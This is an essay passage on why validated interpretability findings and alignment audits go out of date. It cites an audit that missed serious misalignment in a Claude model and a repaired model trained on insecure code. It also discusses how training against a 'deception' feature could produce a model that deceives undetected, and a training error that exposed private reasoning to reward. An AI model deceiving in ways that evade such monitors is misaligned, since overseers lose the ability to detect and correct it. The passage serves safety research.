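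Later in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 showed biased reasoning in a cybersecurity incident. After reviewing the incident, Anthropic wrote that its audit before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such incidents. The miss counts against the audit as a whole and shows that a real audit can miss a serious flaw that nobody planted. It does not show whether better tools for examining the model's internals would have caught the problem.

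### How long a validated finding lasts

A successful prediction supports a finding about a particular model, which the developer will soon retrain or replace. A direction may keep its meaning through extensive training, as persona vectors seem to do, but the model's behavior can change much faster. When Wang and colleagues repaired the model trained on insecure code, its misalignment almost disappeared while latent 10 stayed somewhat active. A developer who still treated that latent as a sign of malicious answers could raise a false alarm.

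A new model has new activations, so researchers must find the feature again before they can use it, as T-Tech did with the character count. The old finding tells them what to look for, but they have to validate it separately in the new model. New tools also require new validation. Lindsey and colleagues do not expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best long-term method, and a replacement may divide a model's activity into different features that need their own labels and tests.

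Detection rates also go out of date. Mythos Preview was a larger advance over Claude Opus 4.6 than earlier releases had been over their predecessors. Anthropic therefore gave less weight to its older models' good record, and said its experience building flawed versions of Sonnet 4 might not apply to a much more capable model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, draws on an assessment of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing very low alignment risk. It notes that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. Relying on the earlier assessment is reasonable if the two models are alike in the ways that matter, but any mistake in it also affects the case for Opus 5. Two months later, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the less favorable rating of "low".

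A finding can also become unreliable because developers act on it. If they repeatedly discard training data or model versions that activate a "deception" feature, they may end up with a model that deceives without activating it. They could also cause this by accident. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalize what its models write in their private reasoning, so that the reasoning stays informative, but a technical error exposed that text to the reward signal in 8 percent of Mythos Preview's training episodes. A safety case that relies on an internal finding should therefore record which model version the researchers tested and whether anyone has since trained against the feature. After each retraining, the developer should retest the original prediction on new prompts and repeat the detection tests on newly planted flaws.
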